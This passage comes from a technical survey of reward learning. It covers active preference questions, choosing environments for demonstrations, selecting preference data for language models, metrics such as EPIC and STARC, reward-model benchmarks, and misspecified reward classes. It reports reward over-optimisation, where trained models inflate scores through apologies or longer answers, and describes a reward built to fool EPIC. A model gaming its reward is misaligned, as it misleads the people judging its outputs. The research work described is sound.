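Despite this weakness, disagreement can work better than information gain in practice. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) compared the two in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using both ensembles and single networks with randomly disabled units, and ensemble disagreement did best. Perhaps a few networks describe the posterior too roughly for information gain's more precise formula to help. The researchers drew their questions from recordings, so they needed no simulator. In one test, the recordings showed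 only trips between random points, but the answers were enough to teach an agent to circle a maze anticlockwise.

### Studies with cars and robots

Most studies of these rules infer a few weights on known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars. In simulations of driving, landing a spacecraft and reaching with a robot arm, Bıyık and colleagues tested whether a demonstration reduces the number of questions needed. After one demonstration, 10 questions gave weights as accurate as 30 questions alone for driving, 35 for landing and 20 for the arm. More demonstrations didn't always help, and on the arm task three were worse than one. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of demonstrating that task well.

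They also argue that demonstrations should come before questions. A demonstration is equally informative at any point, but a program that has already seen it can choose better questions.

Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm twice, once with five demonstrations and Bayesian IRL, and once with one demonstration and 15 questions. They thought the robot trained with questions did the task significantly better. After training on demonstrations alone, the robot often didn't try to reach its target, because the inferred reward put too much weight on avoiding an obstacle.

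This study used volume removal, and one participant found the questions hard to make sense of. Bıyık and colleagues therefore compared volume removal directly with information gain. Information gain found accurate weights faster in all four simulated tasks, with 100 runs each. Fifteen volunteers then answered 15 questions from each rule about simulated driving and a simulated robot that tosses an object into a basket, and 12 did the same for the real arm. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings and preferred the resulting behaviour in the two simulated ones. Allowing the answer "about equal" helped volume removal, because a question with identical options is then no longer the best choice, but information gain still did better.

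Information gain also provides a stopping rule. Bıyık and colleagues prove that if each question carries a penalty in bits, the program should stop when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. With a penalty of 0.4 bits, it wouldn't ask our driver to compare the two roads. Setting the penalty is the hard part, because someone has to decide how many bits a minute of the person's time is worth.

### Waiting for the next question

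The people who trained the arm didn't find answering questions any easier than giving demonstrations. Several complained about the wait of roughly 45 seconds per question. After each answer, the program had to sample from the new posterior and search a continuous space of possible movements for the best pair to show.

Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, reduced the time needed to choose questions by selecting them ten at a time from a prepared list of 500,000. On five simulated tasks, choosing questions one at a time took 79 to 189 seconds per question, while choosing them in batches took about 4 to 6 seconds. For 100 questions on the tossing task, the total wait falls from more than four hours to under seven minutes. Part of this saving comes from the prepared list, since the slower method searched the continuous space of possible questions.

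As in batch Bayesian optimisation, the program chooses each question in a batch with less information, so it may need more questions overall. Bıyık and Sadigh's guarantee allows for up to ten times as many questions with batches of ten, because it rests on the pessimistic assumption that only one question in each batch is useful. When ten people each answered 150 questions per task, about 70 were enough to produce sensible driving, and about 100 were enough to learn how someone wanted the object tossed.

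Taking the ten questions with the highest individual scores works poorly, because they tend to be near copies of one another. Checking every possible batch would take too long. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, point out that there are about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 10 questions from a shortlist of 200. Checking them all at a million per second would take about 700 years.

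One quick alternative is successive elimination, which finds the two most similar questions on the shortlist, drops the less informative one and repeats until ten are left. Another uses a determinantal point process, a probability model that favours varied sets. In its simplest form, it scores a pair of questions with information gains q₁ and q₂ as

(q₁q₂)² (1 − S²)

where S is their similarity, from 0 to 1. A question paired with an exact copy of itself scores zero, however informative it is. For larger batches, the score is the determinant of a matrix, and the program keeps adding whichever question raises it most. This gave the fastest learning of the batch methods on four of five simulated tasks, and successive elimination won on the fifth. It took about 3 seconds per question, compared with 36 to 146 seconds for choosing questions singly.

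Choosing questions one at a time wasn't reliably more informative than choosing them in batches. On the landing and tossing tasks, the search through the continuous space of questions often settled on poor ones. Batches also let several people answer at once, provided they want roughly the same thing. Since early answers change the posterior most, it may make sense to start with small batches and increase their size later.

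### Choosing where the expert acts

A program can also choose which demonstrations to ask for. In most earlier work on active IRL, the program chose starting states or trajectories in a fixed environment, which can't distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping. If the candidates are the hurry reward and its shaped version, watching the driver at the fork for another morning has an information gain of zero. With the slip road open, the two rewards predict different choices, so if the rewards are equally likely, watching one drive has an information gain of 0.29 bits.

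In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) choose the environment from a fixed set. This makes sense when changing the environment takes less effort than giving a demonstration, for example when a laboratory can easily change the weight or friction of the objects a robot handles. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is Boltzmann-rational over whole trajectories, with a known level of reliability.

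For each environment, the method estimates how much the expert's behaviour would change if the weights changed in each direction. A direction that has no effect on behaviour, such as shaping, can't be learned there. The method has two phases:

1. In the warm-up, the expert demonstrates the task in each environment in turn, until the estimated weights are accurate enough to guide the choice of environments.
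2. In the active phase, the program picks the environment that reveals most about the directions it still knows little about. It then asks for a demonstration, updates the weights and repeats.

Villin and colleagues measure error as the reward lost by a policy trained on the inferred weights, in the environment where it does worst. They prove an upper bound on this error that, after the warm-up, falls in proportion to 1/n for n rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. If the expert instead keeps cycling through all the environments, the bound gets worse with each one added. In a new environment, some error may remain however many demonstrations the expert gives, if behaviour there depends on something that no environment in the set reveals.

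In a test with 100 random mazes, choosing the maze reduced the error as much after 20 demonstrations as using the mazes in turn did after 100. This result came from a version that skipped the warm-up, and the proof doesn't cover that version. The full method used a third of its demonstrations on the warm-up and caught up after about 60. Choosing made no difference when all the environments revealed the same information. The program often picked mazes whose goals were out of reach. In those mazes the expert wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the ordinary squares.

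This method needs fewer demonstrations but still a lot of planning, because it has to find an optimal policy for each environment. That takes up most of the computation. Choosing the next environment adds little, because the program reuses those policies. An earlier method by Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues needs extra planning runs in proportion to the round number times the number of environments, so on the order of 5,000 in the 50th round with 100 mazes. Planning is quick in a maze with 49 squares, but if each policy took an hour of deep reinforcement learning, one pass through 100 environments would take about four days. Villin and colleagues suggest training one policy that takes the environment as an input, which would spread the training work across environments.

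### Preference data for language models

Developers of language models collect preferences by asking people which of two responses to a prompt is better. They can use the answers to train a reward model, a neural network that scores responses. They can also use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model itself to make the preferred responses more likely, without a separate reward model. A rule for choosing questions can reduce the number of answers needed, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on which method the developer uses.

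In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models respond to each prompt. An ensemble predicted the quality of each response and estimated the uncertainty, and a selection rule used these predictions to pick two responses to compare. The researchers then used the resulting data to fine-tune a language model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows how much each improved on its starting score, averaged over four benchmarks for the language model and on one benchmark for the reward model.

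| How the pair is chosen | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two responses likely to be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| One small and one large model, no labels | +0.137 | +0.100 |

A language model fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs of responses with a large gap in quality did better than one fine-tuned on 60,000 random pairs. Choosing the most uncertain comparisons did worse than choosing at random. Comparisons between similar responses can give the program a lot of information about its own predictions, but a clear contrast between a good response and a bad one is more useful for training.

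The savings were smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match the results of the full dataset without active selection. The method in the last row pairs a response from a small model with one from a model about 50 times larger and assumes that the larger model's response is better. It needed no judgements and gave the best fine-tuning result, but it produced a poor reward model. Better behaviour after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the data captured what people want. All the other labels came from a language model acting as judge, so the experiment doesn't measure how many human answers active selection would save.

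Random choice can also match active selection in fine-tuning. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that picks the prompts with the most uncertain responses, and then the response pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on responses the models generated during training. The main measure was how often a judge preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's. When an open reward model was the judge, one model trained to avoid harmful responses won 61.5% of comparisons using the rule and 60.9% using random choice. With GPT-5-mini as judge, it won 66% using the rule and 85% using random choice.

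Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs work well because a model's own current responses are already informative enough. The range of responses may also matter, since responses from 30 models of very different sizes vary more in quality than responses from one model.

The rule did help in one case by making training more stable. On some runs with random pairs, a 2-billion-parameter model lost much of its general ability. With a safety-focused reward model as judge, its accuracy on standard tests fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points with random pairs and didn't fall with chosen pairs. Each setting had only three runs, and results with random pairs varied widely, so the size of this benefit is very uncertain.

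### When fewer answers cost more than they save

Suppose an answer costs L, choosing a question costs an extra C, and each chosen question does the work of k random ones. Choosing then pays only if

C < (k − 1)L

Choosing a question can take money or time. If someone waits 79 seconds for a question about driving and takes 10 seconds to answer it, the question must replace almost nine randomly chosen ones to save them any time. Choosing questions in batches cuts the wait to 5.5 seconds, so each question only has to replace 1.6 random ones.

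For language models, the active rule mostly adds computation. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, a cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with the active rule and 9 seconds with random choice. Since k was near or below 1 in most of their tests, even expensive answers wouldn't justify the extra computation.

Melikidze and colleagues' method can reduce the number of answers needed by five-sixths, but it requires 30 responses per prompt. Collecting 10,000 answers this way takes 300,000 responses, while collecting 60,000 answers with two responses per prompt takes 120,000. The method therefore generates 180,000 extra responses to save 50,000 answers. This is probably worthwhile if doctors or lawyers have to judge the responses, but it may not be if another language model judges them. Melikidze and colleagues suggest choosing which models to use before generating any responses,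 which would avoid most of the extra responses.

### When the reward class is wrong

Every selection rule here scores questions using the candidates in the reward class, so if the class is misspecified, the program may avoid the questions that would reveal the problem. For example, the driver from earlier hates only the cliff stretch of the scenic road, but the reward class only counts scenic stretches. Asking the driver to compare the two stretches would expose the mistake, but the predicted information gain is zero, so the program never asks that question.

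Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, measured this effect with a robot that plays mini-golf. They compared a linear reward with a Gaussian process, which can represent curved reward functions because it assumes only that similar shots have similar rewards. (Here the Gaussian process predicts the reward itself, not a candidate's score as in Bayesian optimisation.) Let Δ be the predicted difference in reward between two shots, g the variance of that difference, and σ the noise in the person's judgement. The information gain is then approximately

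h(Φ(Δ / √(2σ² + g))) − √(c / (c + 2g)) · exp(−Δ² / (c + 2g)), where c = πσ² ln 2

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and h(p) is the entropy of an answer with probability p. If σ = 1, g = 4 and the two shots have the same predicted reward, the gain is 1 − 0.46 = 0.54 bits. Comparing a shot with itself gives g = 0, so the gain is zero.

Ten people each gave eight targets different scores, which the robot didn't know. For each method, they answered 15 questions about which of two shots they preferred. The researchers then tested how well the inferred reward predicted answers to new random questions, and people rated the shot that the robot considered best.

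| Reward class | Questions | Correct predictions | Rating of best shot (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Chosen | 62% | 3.4 |
| Gaussian process | Random | 62% | 5.1 |
| Gaussian process | Chosen | 74% | 6.9 |

Under a linear reward, the best shot is always near a corner of the range of speeds and angles. The linear method therefore produced questions mainly about extreme shots, and it couldn't represent a preference for a target in the middle. Random questions with a flexible reward class led to better shots than carefully chosen questions with a class that was too simple.

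A flexible class also has drawbacks. In simulations where the true reward was linear, the linear method learned faster, although the Gaussian process eventually matched it. Gaussian processes also need much more computation when there are many features, and this robot's reward had only two. Whichever class a researcher uses, it is worth asking a few random questions and checking how well the model predicts the answers, because the selection rule did not choose those questions.

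## Judging a learned reward without training a policy on it

It is a good sign if a learned reward correctly predicts a person's answers, but fully testing it means training a policy on it and looking at what the policy does. That takes a separate training run for every reward.

The full test can also mislead. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) that a good reward will fail the test if the training algorithm doesn't manage to optimise it. A bad reward can also pass. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The trained agent correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three. Comparing the learned reward directly with the person's true reward would reveal this mistake without any training.

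### The EPIC distance

Subtracting one reward from the other doesn't work, because rewards with very different numbers can imply the same behaviour. Gleave and colleagues' method, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), first removes these differences:

1. Remove any potential shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM. Here m(s) is the average reward for leaving state s with a random action and a random next state, and M is the average of m over all states.
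2. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions.
3. Convert it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

In the example, the person is either at home or in the park, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If they like the park, they get a reward of 1 for each step they stay there. Shaping this reward with a potential of 2 for the park gives 1.8 for walking to the park, −2 for walking home and 0.8 for staying in the park. The table shows both rewards, their shared adjusted form, and the adjusted forms of two other candidates.

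| Transition | Likes the park | Likes the park, shaped | Both, adjusted | Likes both places, adjusted | Likes home, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home to home | 0 | 0 | −0.225 | 0.5 | 0.725 |
| Home to park | 0 | 1.8 | 0.225 | −0.5 | −0.725 |
| Park to home | 0 | −2 | −0.725 | −0.5 | 0.225 |
| Park to park | 1 | 0.8 | 0.725 | 0.5 | −0.225 |

In the unshaped version, m is 0.5 for the park and 0 for home, so M is 0.25. Staying in the park becomes 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.725. The two versions of liking the park are at a distance of 0 from each other. Liking both places has a correlation of 0.47 with liking the park, which gives a distance of 0.52. Liking home has a correlation of −0.57, which gives a distance of 0.89. Without step 1, the distance from the unshaped version would be 0.60 for the shaped version and 0.46 for liking both places, so the equivalent reward would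 look like the worse match.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a maze in which an agent has to get around a wall. They learned rewards in four ways, measured how far each was from the true reward, and then trained policies on them in both the original maze and one with the wall moved. The returns in the table are totals under the true reward, and higher (closer to zero) is better.

| Reward | EPIC, random behaviour | EPIC, random and expert behaviour | Return, original maze | Return, new maze |
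|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC clearly separates the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones, though it doesn't order the good ones correctly for the new maze. The last row shows Mirage, a reward that Gleave and colleagues designed to make EPIC fail. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Random behaviour rarely reaches that spot, so Mirage scores better than any learned reward on random data. With expert behaviour added, the data include enough transitions past the wall for EPIC to detect the difference.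 The sample therefore needs to cover every plausible transition, including ones a good policy wouldn't make.

EPIC also bounds the reward lost by following the best policy for the learned reward. The loss is at most 16K/(1 − γ) times the EPIC distance times the typical size of the true reward, where K measures how much more often the optimal policies make a transition than the sample does. With 144 states, four actions and uniform sampling, K can be as high as 82,944. At a discount factor of 0.95, the multiplier is then about 27 million, so the bound is uninformative unless the distance is below roughly two in a million. The experiments are therefore a better reason to use EPIC than the bound is.

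### STARC metrics

EPIC's adjustment averages over random next states, so it may include many impossible transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises this because a learned reward can be inaccurate on transitions unlike its training data. EPIC also treats some equivalent rewards as different. Suppose a drawbridge on the short road is up half the time. A driver who loses 2 when it's up and nothing when it's down will plan exactly like one who always loses 1, but EPIC assigns the two rewards a positive distance.

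Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, fix both problems by using the environment's transition probabilities. STARC is a family of metrics. A convenient member works as follows:

1. Choose any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and compute its value V(s) in each state under the reward.
2. Replace each reward with its expected value over next states, minus V(s), plus γ times the expected V(s′).
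3. Divide the resulting table by its overall size, such as the square root of the sum of squares.
4. Measure the distance between the two tables.

Step 2 measures how much better each action is than the fixed policy's usual behaviour. It takes one policy evaluation per reward and no search for the best policy.

In a given environment, a STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. Suppose the learned reward favours switching from one policy to another. Skalse and colleagues prove that the true reward lost by switching is at most

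U × (best possible total − worst possible total) × distance

where U is a constant. They also prove a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some switch the learned reward approves of would do real damage. EPIC has neither guarantee in this form. The constants depend on the environment and the metric, however, so a distance of 0.1 may be harmless in one environment and serious in another.

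Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states. The correlation between distance and the reward actually lost was 0.86 for STARC and 0.78 for EPIC. STARC is harder to estimate when states are continuous. For a simulated robot arm, sampling noise raised the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it to 0.90, when the real distance is 0. The estimated distance to the true reward's exact opposite was 1.71. The order was still correct, so the estimates can be used to rank rewards but not as absolute distances.

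Both methods need a true reward for comparison, as does the simpler measure in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), which checks whether two rewards rank a set of trajectories alike. The paper uses this measure because training even one policy in its environments took too much computation. Outside benchmarks, there usually isn't a true reward. When there is none, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping learned rewards by their distances from one another and trusting the larger groups more, since several methods arrived at a similar answer. That agreement is weak evidence if the methods share the same data or reward class. Grouping can also save computation, because training one policy per group avoids repeating the test on nearly identical rewards.

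### Accuracy and best-of-n for language models

For language models, a full test means fine-tuning a model on each reward model and having people judge the results. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) did this for only nine reward models because of the cost. An 8-billion-parameter language model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model chose a preferred and a rejected response to every prompt, and the researchers used DPO to fine-tune a copy of the language model on each one's choices. They then put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes.

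The best copy scored 1216, the worst 1172, and the original model 1178. Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement, including the largest in the study, which had 340 billion parameters.

Frick and colleagues then looked for measures that need little compute and would have predicted these scores. The best was accuracy on human comparisons, the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response people preferred. It had a correlation of 0.77 with the Arena scores. Giving more weight to each reward model's weakest categories raised this to 0.80, perhaps because training can exploit a weakness in any category. Scores on RewardBench, then the most widely used benchmark, correlated negatively with the Arena scores. The study covered only nine reward models, so a 95% interval for the 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The 0.77 is also probably somewhat too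 high, because accuracy was the best of many measures they tried.

Best-of-n sampling comes closer to how a reward model will be used. A language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and an answer key shows whether the pick is correct. The same responses can be reused, so testing another reward model only requires scoring them again. Raising n makes the search for high scores more thorough. If the picks improve at first and then get worse as n grows, the reward model is giving its highest scores to bad responses. Frick and colleagues saw this pattern in many reward models on a coding benchmark, with n at most 32.

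In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested how well their benchmark predicts a reward model's performance at choosing among sampled responses and at training a language model. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with one good response and three bad ones. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on other tasks when the reward model picked the best of 16 responses. They then used 17 reward models to train a language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The benchmark identified the worst reward models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models. Some high scorers did badly because they were built from a different base model than the one being trained, or had learned from different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying the recipe of a top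 reward model instead of using the model itself.

More recent benchmarks are still weak predictors of how reward models rank in downstream use. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models capture individual preferences. Its ranking of the models had a correlation of only 0.26 with their ranking under best-of-n sampling and 0.37 with their ranking under PPO. The paper's two comparison benchmarks had correlations of 0.14 or below.

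### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Accuracy depends only on which of two responses gets the higher score, but training also depends on how large the difference is. Suppose a language model gives one of two answers to a prompt, each half the time. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49 and uses the rest of its range only for answers that the language model never writes. Another scores them 1 and 0. Both rank the pair correctly, but the scores have a variance of 0.0001 under the first and 0.25 under the second. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a lower limit on training time that is proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. In this example, the limit is about 14 times as high for the first reward model as for the second.

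To test this, Razin and colleagues used a strong reward model as the "true" reward and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on six substitutes. Five were ordinary reward models that correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own responses. The sixth ranked every pair correctly, but the researchers had squeezed its scores together, and training on it improved the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate models did. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the reward model's scores and −0.51 with accuracy on a standard dataset. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlation with accuracy may not be typical, because the artificial sixth model pulls it down.

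Reward variance depends on the language model as well as the reward model, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every language model. Razin and colleagues confirmed that the best reward model changed from one language model to another.

Some ranking errors can even help training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified form of training in which the push towards each response is its probability times its reward minus the current average reward, or p × (r − average). Suppose the language model gives a bad response (reward 0) 70% of the time, a mediocre one (0.5) 29% of the time and an excellent one (1) 1% of the time. The average is 0.155, so the push is 0.29 × 0.345, or about 0.1, towards the mediocre response and 0.01 × 0.845, or about 0.008, towards the excellent one. The model learns to give the mediocre response and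 can keep giving it for a long time. If a faulty reward model scores the mediocre response at 0, only the excellent one gets a positive push, yet an accuracy benchmark would count that score as a mistake. Shang and colleagues' versions of accuracy, which weight errors by how much harm they do, usually predicted the trained model's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

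### Reward over-optimisation

A policy trained hard on an imperfect reward eventually produces outputs that score well without being good, which is called reward over-optimisation. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. This flaw hardly affects accuracy if few of the test responses contain apologies, but training a policy on the reward can make apologies common.

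Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimised language models against those, and tracked the scores from the large one. They measured how far a language model had moved by its KL divergence from the starting model, which is zero if no probabilities have changed. With d as the square root of this divergence, the true gain was close to

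d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. The best-of-n gain peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance it has disappeared. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. More comparisons and larger reward models led to better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance.

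The KL divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for 16 responses, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. Reaching 20 would take 1.3 billion responses. Reinforcement learning changes the model step by step and can go much further, so a reward model may pass a best-of-16 test and still fail late in training. The two divergences aren't directly comparable, since reinforcement learning also needs a larger one to achieve the same improvement. No single divergence is safe for every reward model either. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the peak must depend on how many comparisons the reward model learned from.

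Over-optimisation limits every substitute for training. EPIC, accuracy and best-of-n all evaluate a reward on outputs collected beforehand, but training a policy on the reward changes which outputs occur. Mirage is designed to exploit this gap. In the Fetch-Reach experiment, a better fit to the demonstrations coincided with a worse policy.

### Previewing the trained policy

In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) try to predict the trained language model from models already trained on other rewards. When training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by the exponential of its reward divided by the strength of the penalty. Adding rewards therefore means multiplying policies. If training on a brevity reward triples the odds of a short answer over a long one, training on half that reward should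 multiply them by √3, or about 1.7.

To preview the result of training on a new reward, PoEM scores a small sample of responses with that reward, uses regression to find the mixture of old policies that best matches the scores, and generates text from that mixture. This resembles successor features, but uses trained models in place of features. The experiments used small language models, mostly with 0.6 billion parameters. When the new reward combined old ones, the preview was often about as close to the result of actual training as a second training run was. On mathematics problems, the preview predicted the trained model's accuracy to within 1.3 percentage points and its average response length to within 15 tokens.

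For rewards that weren't combinations of old ones, Hamidieh and colleagues first checked how well the regression predicted scores on held-out responses. They counted a preview as a failure if it recovered less than half of the gain and ended up no closer to the trained model than the starting model was. By this measure, 3 of 23 previews failed when the regression predicted well, compared with 15 of 27 when it predicted badly. But the check also relies on sampled responses, so PoEM can miss a reward that training would exploit in rare cases. Hamidieh and colleagues haven't tested whether PoEM predicts unintended effects, so it can't yet replace training as a test for over-optimisation.

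### Testing in stages

It makes sense to use the quick tests to choose which rewards get the slow ones. Suppose there are 100 learned rewards, and that a screen takes 5 minutes per reward, a short training run 2 hours and a full run 20 hours. Screening all of them, then giving the best 20 a short run and the best 4 a full run, takes about 128 hours, compared with 2,000 hours for 100 full runs.

In control tasks, we can screen learned rewards by checking how well each one predicts held-out choices and using EPIC to group near-duplicates. If there is a trusted reward to compare with, we can use STARC instead of EPIC. For reward models, the screen should cover accuracy, the weakest category, the variance of the scores and a best-of-n curve. The responses used in the screen should come from the language model that will be trained. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), reward models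 trained on other models' responses got better on their own validation data but didn't improve performance on the final task.

How many rewards to keep depends on how well the screen predicts the outcome. If screen scores and outcomes are both normally distributed and their correlation is 0.77, the best of 100 rewards will be among the top 20 on the screen about 94% of the time. With a correlation of 0.37, it will be in the top 20 only about 54% of the time, and keeping more rewards and making the short runs shorter would be better.

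**Short runs** should use the same starting policy and algorithm as the final run, with people or an answer key judging fresh outputs along the way, because the training reward alone can be misleading. In *R-Align* (2026), the training reward rose steadily with each of two reward models that had similar benchmark scores, but the quality of one of the resulting language models collapsed. Growing response length is another warning sign. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a language model trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its scores mainly by writing longer answers, while lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

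*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) is a good example of monitoring because it compared the reward with an answer key on all 25,600 responses from each run. For its own method, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 steps, with no sign of over-optimisation. It also found that 57% of the groups of eight responses used for training were all correct or all incorrect, so the reward gave the model almost nothing to learn from them.

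Short runs favour rewards that produce quick gains. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, training on a less accurate reward model at first raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. With longer training on such a substitute, however, the true reward levels off sooner and may fall. A reward whose true score is still rising at the end of a short run may therefore be a better choice than one whose score rose faster but has already flattened.

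The few rewards that remain should each get more than one full training run, with different random seeds, because results vary even when the reward is the same. People should examine the policies' behavior as well as their scores, and do so in situations that differ from training, because that is where a wrong second choice in the reward shows up. Saving copies of the policy throughout each run lets people return to a version from before the true score began to fall.

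## Checking whether the reward class leaves out what people want

A posterior probability only measures how plausible a candidate is relative to the others, so a candidate that predicts poorly can still have a high one. Suppose a person makes 20 two-way choices. Candidate A gives each observed choice a probability of 0.5, and candidate B gives each a probability of 0.4. A's likelihood is (0.5/0.4)²⁰, or about 87, times B's, so with equal priors A has a posterior probability of nearly 99%. Yet A predicts the choices no better than a coin toss. More data of the same kind makes the posterior more misleading, raising A's probability to 99.99% after 40 choices.

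The driver at the fork was already a mild case of this problem. After three mornings, the scenery reward had a posterior probability of 0.82, but its likelihood was 0.104, below the 0.125 for choosing by coin flip. Three mornings are too few to prove anything, but if the same pattern continued for a hundred, it would be fairly clear that neither candidate reward was right.

A reward class is misspecified if it doesn't contain the person's true reward function, often because it lacks a feature the person cares about. Even if the class does contain it, the likelihood can be wrong, because it relies on a model of how people act and a list of the options they had.

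### Corrections about a feature the robot lacks

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies a robot arm that carries a cup while people correct it by pushing. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the cup's distance from the table. The standard method shifts the weights in the direction that a push changed the features. Suppose the robot has no feature for distance from people, and someone pushes the arm away from their body. If the push also happens to lower the cup, the robot learns to stay closer to the table, even though the person didn't ask for that.

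Their solution is to check whether the push was an efficient way to produce the change. Someone who wants the cup lower will push it straight down. A mostly sideways push that lowers it a little takes far more effort than necessary, so it probably had another purpose. They estimate the person's apparent reliability as

α̂ = k / (2 × (actual effort − least effort))

Here k is the number of joints, effort is the squared size of the push, and the least effort is the effort of the gentlest push with the same effect on the features. With seven joints, a push with an effort of 10 gives α̂ = 3.5 if the least effort is 9, and 0.39 if it is 1.

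To find out which values of α̂ are suspicious, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push the robot to correct one feature, either the distance from the table, the distance from the person or the angle of the cup. The robot recorded the pushes without learning from them. The researchers then calculated α̂ as if the robot knew about only some of the features. It was close to zero for pushes aimed at unknown features and significantly higher, though very variable, for the rest. The pushes aimed at unknown features still changed the known ones noticeably, so a method that treated every push as a correction to the known features would have learned things people didn't intend.

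In the new method, the size of each update depends on the probability that the push concerned a known feature. Twelve people tested it on four tasks. In two of them, the robot lacked the feature people had to correct, and its movements ended up significantly closer to the desired ones than with the standard method. In the other two, there was no significant difference. People also noticed less unintended learning, but they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task, which makes sense because ignoring a push doesn't teach the robot what the person wanted.

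In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to whole demonstrations. They computed a joint posterior over the reward weights and the reliability α. The robot's three reward features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop.

| Demonstration | Posterior over the weights | Most probable α |
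|---|---|---|
| Computed optimum for staying near the table | Concentrated on the right weights | Highest available |
| A person's attempt at the same task | Peaks at the right weights, but more spread out | Moderately high |
| Computed optimum for staying away from the person | Almost even | Lowest available |

The third demonstration was flawless, but it looked random under every candidate because the robot had no feature for distance from the person.

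Estimating α this way requires weights of a fixed length, since doubling the reward has the same effect as doubling α. It adds little computation in the Boltzmann model, where the Q-values don't depend on α, so a program can try ten values of α after a single planning run. The maximum-entropy model's softened values do depend on α, so each α normally needs its own run. Bobu and colleagues avoided the extra runs by comparing every demonstration with the same 1,500 precomputed trajectories. They say this way of sampling has no theoretical justification, though it worked well in practice.

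### Errors in the model of the person

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how accurate the model of the person has to be. They measured the model's error as the KL divergence between the assumed and actual action probabilities.

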